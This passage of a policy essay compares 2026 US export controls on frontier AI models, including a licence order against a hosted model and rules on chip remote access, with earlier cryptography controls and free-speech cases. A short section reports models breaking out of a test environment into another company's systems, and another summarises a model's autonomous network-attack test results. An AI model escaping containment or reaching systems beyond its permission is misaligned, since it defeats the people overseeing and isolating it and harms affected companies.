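He reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these promises. The company also brought Fable back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and warned that an older model would handle some routine coding for a time. It promised the government access to models and their safeguards before release. Commerce dropped the licence requirement and got from Anthropic much the kind of cooperation that the executive order of 2 June had only invited. Fox Business reported that it was not immediately clear which change or assurance had persuaded officials.

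It is harder to show that outside pressure mattered. Losing the use of its two best products gave Anthropic a strong reason to make concessions, but that does not explain why officials accepted them. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That is plausible, but he was an outside commentator. Lutnick said the review would strengthen "America's leadership in AI", which may reflect worry about foreign competitors, though officials say this about most AI policies.

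Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. Legal commentators criticised the letter, and members of Congress asked awkward questions about it. This criticism may have made officials keener to settle, but Lutnick didn't mention it among his reasons. The timing is also weak evidence that it did, because the official who spoke to Axios on the first day had already suggested that the lockdown might last only a few weeks.

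### The November rule

In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access that deals mainly with chips. It took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on chips abroad that they could not import. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold low, at less than half the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence as a small order.

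According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when someone uses the remote computing power to train or supply AI models for companies in the restricted countries. This might make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips to train a rival to Fable. But the rule did not revive June's requirement of a licence for every foreigner who uses a particular model, so a Canadian programmer could go on using Fable. It also formally abolished the Biden administration's control category for model weights.

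Lawyers again questioned the bureau's authority. WilmerHale noted that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law, and then issued the rule without one. The bill had not become law by mid-November. Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

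## Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI research

Academic cryptographers in the 1980s published papers, and a competent programmer could build a cipher from one. An AI developer can publish a paper, but it can also publish a model's weights, or keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet. Anthropic was selling access to Fable 5 over the internet when the Commerce Department required licences for it in June 2026.

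| | Research paper | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider receives | A method | A working model | Answers |
| What the outsider needs to use it | Data and enough chips to train a model | Enough chips to run the model | An internet connection |
| Can the developer take it back? | No | No | Yes, within hours |

### Demand for AI and the habit of secrecy

Demand for AI is far larger than the banks' demand for ciphers was, but it gives researchers less reason to publish. Hellman and Rivest worked at universities, where publication brings credit. Most of the people who build leading AI models work for companies, and publishing a method helps their competitors. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 in 2020. In 2023 it withheld GPT-4's size, training method and computing power, and gave competition as one of its reasons.

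Other signs of secrecy are less direct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of AI that is much smarter than people at everything. It charts the computing power behind notable models, but has confident estimates for only some because so little data was public. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research. Some companies still publish a good deal. The developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models, described how they made them, and Scher cites a study of the methods used in both.

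Commercial secrecy gives a government part of what the NSA wanted, without a law. Scher thinks that if the leading laboratories neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders will have only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind. But he doubts that a company's security could keep out a well-resourced state, and algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Secrecy probably works better against university scientists and small competitors than against foreign intelligence agencies.

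Customers are more likely to defend open weights than to defend papers. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter calling open-weight models an important part of American AI because anyone can inspect, modify and run them on their own equipment. Microsoft also earns money when companies rent its computing power to run such models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes an industry campaign against restrictions that some officials had suggested for Chinese open models.

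In 1987, banks defended DES because their machines already used it. A company that depends on a downloaded model likewise need not care whether laboratories publish papers.

### Source code in the courts

Papers still have the strongest legal protection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic research on AI and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less fully. If officials classified such research, courts would presume the restriction unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher favor government restrictions on dangerous AI, so they had little reason to exaggerate this obstacle. Justice Department lawyers raised a similar objection to licensing cryptography papers in 1978.

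The law on computer code comes largely from two disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to make a point about the export rules, known as the ITAR. The rules covered encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because it was easy to build a cipher from a hash function. Snuffle did it in fewer than four printed pages. The version he sent to the State Department left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

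The State Department told Daniel Bernstein he needed a licence to export his encryption source code, his paper about the method and a set of instructions in English. In June 1995, after he had sued, it dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence. Judge Patel then ruled for him, and the government appealed.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the export rules, by then under the Commerce Department, were a prior restraint on scientific expression and lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They had to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the president had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not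 go to court.

The majority called its holding narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive. It distinguished scientific ideas from encryption products and thought that stopping the ideas would intrude on the core of what the First Amendment protects. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, replied that most people who receive encryption code want to encrypt something and have no interest in its ideas. He saw the code as a tool that academics occasionally use to communicate. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own work, but that this did not justify striking down the rules for everyone.

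The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it. The court ordered a larger group of its judges to rehear the case, but they never ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of the five needed a licence. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic copy could have needed a licence. The trial court held that what the code did outweighed anything it expressed.

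In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it. Commerce had just relaxed its rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were lawful.

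Bernstein and Junger therefore gave programmers a good argument but did not settle the question. A newer case, brought by Defense Distributed, makes the argument harder to use. The company publishes designs for 3D-printed guns and challenged a New Jersey law restricting the files. In February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its claim (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the five-factor test the court set out for when code counts as speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be speech but found that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

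In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something must show any further sign of expressiveness to be protected as speech. The answer would matter a great deal to an AI developer that wanted to publish model weights.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the encryption cases do not protect weights. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert cannot look at a model's billions of weights and say what they mean. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something, which puts them closer to object code, the machine-readable form that the Ninth Circuit's opinion did not cover.

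Rozenshtein argues that a model is not speech just because people can learn from it by examining it. He borrows a comparison from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover nearly everything.

Several other writers agree with him about weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, treat releasing them as conduct, and Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers free-speech objections to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, including the objection that it would make weights harder to distribute. The article, written by people who disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, calls the objections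 "quite weak".

Digital rights groups are more hopeful. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the NTIA, which once competed with the NSA over cryptography, that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor its policy on open models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, now argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption.

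The Ninth Circuit's opinion offers some support for this position. The judges valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the author's claims, and scientists can test a developer's claims about a model much more thoroughly if they have its weights. But the judges treated testing as an extra benefit of code that people could already read. The weights of a large model are too long for anyone to read. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 billion pages if printed at a thousand numbers to a page.

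Rozenshtein therefore has the better argument about weights as such, though he allows exceptions. For example, someone might release a model to protest regulation, or a ban might interfere with users' right to run the model. In 2024 he played down the second problem because most people used models in the cloud and did not need the weights. That answer looks weaker since June 2026, when a government order made a company switch off two cloud models for everyone.

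So far, government policy has done more than the Constitution to keep open weights legal. The Commerce Department exempted published weights from its January 2025 rule because it judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department could revise that judgment even if courts' views on free speech stayed the same.

### Who could defend a hosted model

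Someone who uses a hosted model receives sentences, which look more like speech than weights do. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) attacks one of the first judges to consider whether a language model's output is speech, who was not convinced that it is. Mark and Scher take the middle position that the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a model but gives the model no rights of its own. Paradis (2024) thinks laws aimed at language models raise urgent free-speech questions. He starts from a Supreme Court case about social media companies, in which a majority said that old protections for editors also cover the companies' choices about what to show users.

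The June order mainly concerned foreigners, who would have difficulty using these arguments. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit relied on his right to speak, not on foreigners' right to listen. A programmer in Toronto who lost access to Fable probably could not have sued on free-speech grounds, so an American user or Anthropic would have had to bring the case.

*The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who asked who outside the laboratories could bring such a case. Ball thought "code is speech" was no longer enough and wanted cases showing that making, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression. One American customer, Legion, sued but dropped its claims when the government lifted the order.

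Hosted models may also have a defence in the export rules. Harvard Law Review points out that the rules exempt widely disseminated software, and says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. The obvious weakness is that Fable's users never received the software. But if the government replies that using Fable amounts to receiving it, then many people had already received it before the order. Bernstein could not have relied on this exemption, because the Commerce rules of the 1990s expressly excluded encryption software from it.

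### A close rival in one country

In 1982 a European workshop on cryptography drew participants from 14 nations. By contrast, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that two states, the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI systems. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so foreign competitors now give away working models as well as ideas.

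Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what is compared. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models catch up in only a few months. Scher and colleagues compared countries instead, and estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one skill directly. On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, they published an assessment of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

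| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser engine exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in an attack on a simulated company network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's one success means anyone with enough chips can now run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It was still well behind the closed models, particularly at the most severe kind of exploit.

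The testers switched off safeguards on the closed models, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score depends on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap between open and closed models "real but narrowing", but the test offers only modest evidence that it is narrowing. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the benchmark, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model, so open models are improving. Whether they are catching up also depends on how much the closed models improved over the same period.

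Research abroad weakens the case for keeping American papers secret, as it did in the 1980s. It weakens the case for restricting open weights even more, because a ban on American releases would leave users with Chinese ones. But an international agreement is also easier to imagine than it was for cryptography, because the United States and China hold most of the computing power behind frontier AI. Suppressing cryptography in 1982 would have taken the help of many governments.

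### What an idea costs to use

Frontier AI research differs from cryptography most in how much computation it requires. Diffie and Hellman's key exchange takes a few hundred multiplications, and two people can do it on paper with small numbers. Training a leading AI model takes around 10²⁶ operations.

Finding a new method is much cheaper than training a leading model. According to the study that Scher cites, about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or about 10²¹ operations. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would have cost a university about $250,000. If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

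- Eight chips perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- They finish 10²¹ operations in about three days.
- They would need about 800 years for 10²⁶.

AI papers are about as hard to control as cryptography papers were. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight chips in the world. But readers can do less with an AI paper than they could with a cryptography paper. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important improvements varies with scale. A small laboratory may publish a promising method without being able to show that it works in a leading model.

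Chips also give governments something physical to control. Cipher machines were physical too, but export licensing could not stop people abroad from programming DES themselves. Nobody can make advanced AI chips just by reading about them, and only a few factories produce them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations restricted chip exports to China.

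Scher and colleagues would go much further. Their draft treaty has four main limits:

- Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- Training above 10²⁴ is illegal.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside a monitored facility.

At the speed assumed above, an unmonitored group with 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, used about four times that many operations.

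The authors want to restrict research as well because better methods weaken these limits. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Four years of such progress would cut the number by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴, just above the treaty's legal limit. Single discoveries can bring the number down faster. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

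Chip controls also become much less effective once somebody publishes a model's weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A small company could rent enough chips to run the full Kimi K3, but few people could run it quickly at home. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model's weights occupy 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 16 H100s (1.28 terabytes).

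Export control can therefore do more in AI than it could in cryptography. It can slow the training of a foreign model, which has no parallel in the NSA's licensing of cipher machines, and the June order showed that it can also shut down a hosted model. It has the least effect on papers and weights that are already public.

### Incidents in the news

Press coverage in 1977 was mostly about an intelligence agency threatening professors, while in 2026 reporters also cover what AI models have done. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the coverage described the models as having "gone rogue", according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who object that this shifts responsibility away from the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In August the BBC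 reported that Meta was the latest company to say its AI had hacked another company.

The NSA had no stories of accidents and victims to support its case, so the public mainly saw the threat to researchers. By contrast, AI companies announce their own accidents, and journalists can interview the victims.

The industry is also divided over how fast to develop AI. According to EFF, Anthropic's chief executive called for a pause in development, and the company had added to public anxiety by initially describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. Some cryptographers came to accept that the NSA had a legitimate concern, but they did not campaign for a halt to cryptography.

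Warnings from companies call for some caution. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that developers need enormous investment, and suggest that they make alarming announcements partly to attract attention. That may be true of some announcements, but wanting attention is an unlikely reason for a company to admit that it broke into another firm's computers.

This coverage need not make the public hostile to academic papers. The incidents involved models, often with reduced safeguards, so a rule about testing or release would address them more directly than a ban on publishing mathematics. But a government that wanted a law restricting research would find more public sympathy than Inman did.

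### Disputes over the precedent

EFF makes the strongest claim for continuity. It says that its litigation in the 1990s helped establish that "code is speech", and that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them on one company without clear standards. Rozenshtein thinks the slogan is too broad. He reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that code can be speech, and he thinks a court has to ask what a particular piece of code is for.

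EFF's complaint about standards is stronger than its slogan. Harmon in 1978 and the Ninth Circuit in 1999 both objected that officials could refuse a licence for vague reasons and without prompt court review. In its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department did not say what the company would have to change to get a licence. If courts decide that a restriction on a model burdens somebody's speech, its procedure will matter as much as it did for encryption. Otherwise, this part of the precedent will not help.

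Mark and Scher prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act let the government classify research done outside government. They also discuss how physicists kept their work secret before the government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers from publication, including one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

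The graphite episode shows that withholding a paper can matter a great deal, but it also depended on luck, since a correct German measurement would have made the secrecy useless. The physicists were also a small group who feared the same enemy, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger and work for competing companies, many of them in China, the country American officials most want to slow down.

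### Proposals to review AI papers

Scher revives the idea of prepublication review as one of 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty against dangerous AI research. Companies and researchers close to the frontier would have to submit their results before publishing them. Officials, probably using automated classifiers, would check whether the work was on a forbidden subject. In a related proposal, researchers would register their plans before starting.

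Scher's review lacks almost every feature that made the NSA's voluntary system of the 1980s acceptable to academics. Authors could not refuse to take part, and someone who carried out forbidden research might go to prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

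There would also be many more authors. The NSA read papers from a field of a few dozen researchers, whereas Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI. Automated screening might handle their papers, but it would have to recognise a dangerous idea before anyone had tested it at full scale, and Scher admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

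He deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. That is reasonable in a paper about verification, but the NSA had the same difficulty in practice and would not tell Hellman which subjects to avoid. A rule against more efficient training, for instance, would cover work that makes dangerous models cheaper, and could also cover work that lets a hospital train a small model on its own records. Scher and colleagues promise exemptions for safe, specialised uses, but a method for training one kind of model often works for another.

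Scher's two legal precedents for the review are weaker than they look. The Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications, and an AI researcher can publish without filing one. The Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule classifies nuclear weapons information from the moment it is created, and no court has settled whether that rule is constitutional.

Review is more promising as a condition for releasing models than for publishing papers. Mark and Scher think courts would probably let the government require approval before a company released a model, if the procedure had proper safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a milder version for open weights, in which developers decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its use. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban on open models but wants the government to include them in its risk reviews.

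Compulsory approval would still need an Act of Congress, because courts now expect clear legislation before an agency claims a major new power. The NSA never found enough support for such an Act. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist either. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", though they think theirs are necessary.
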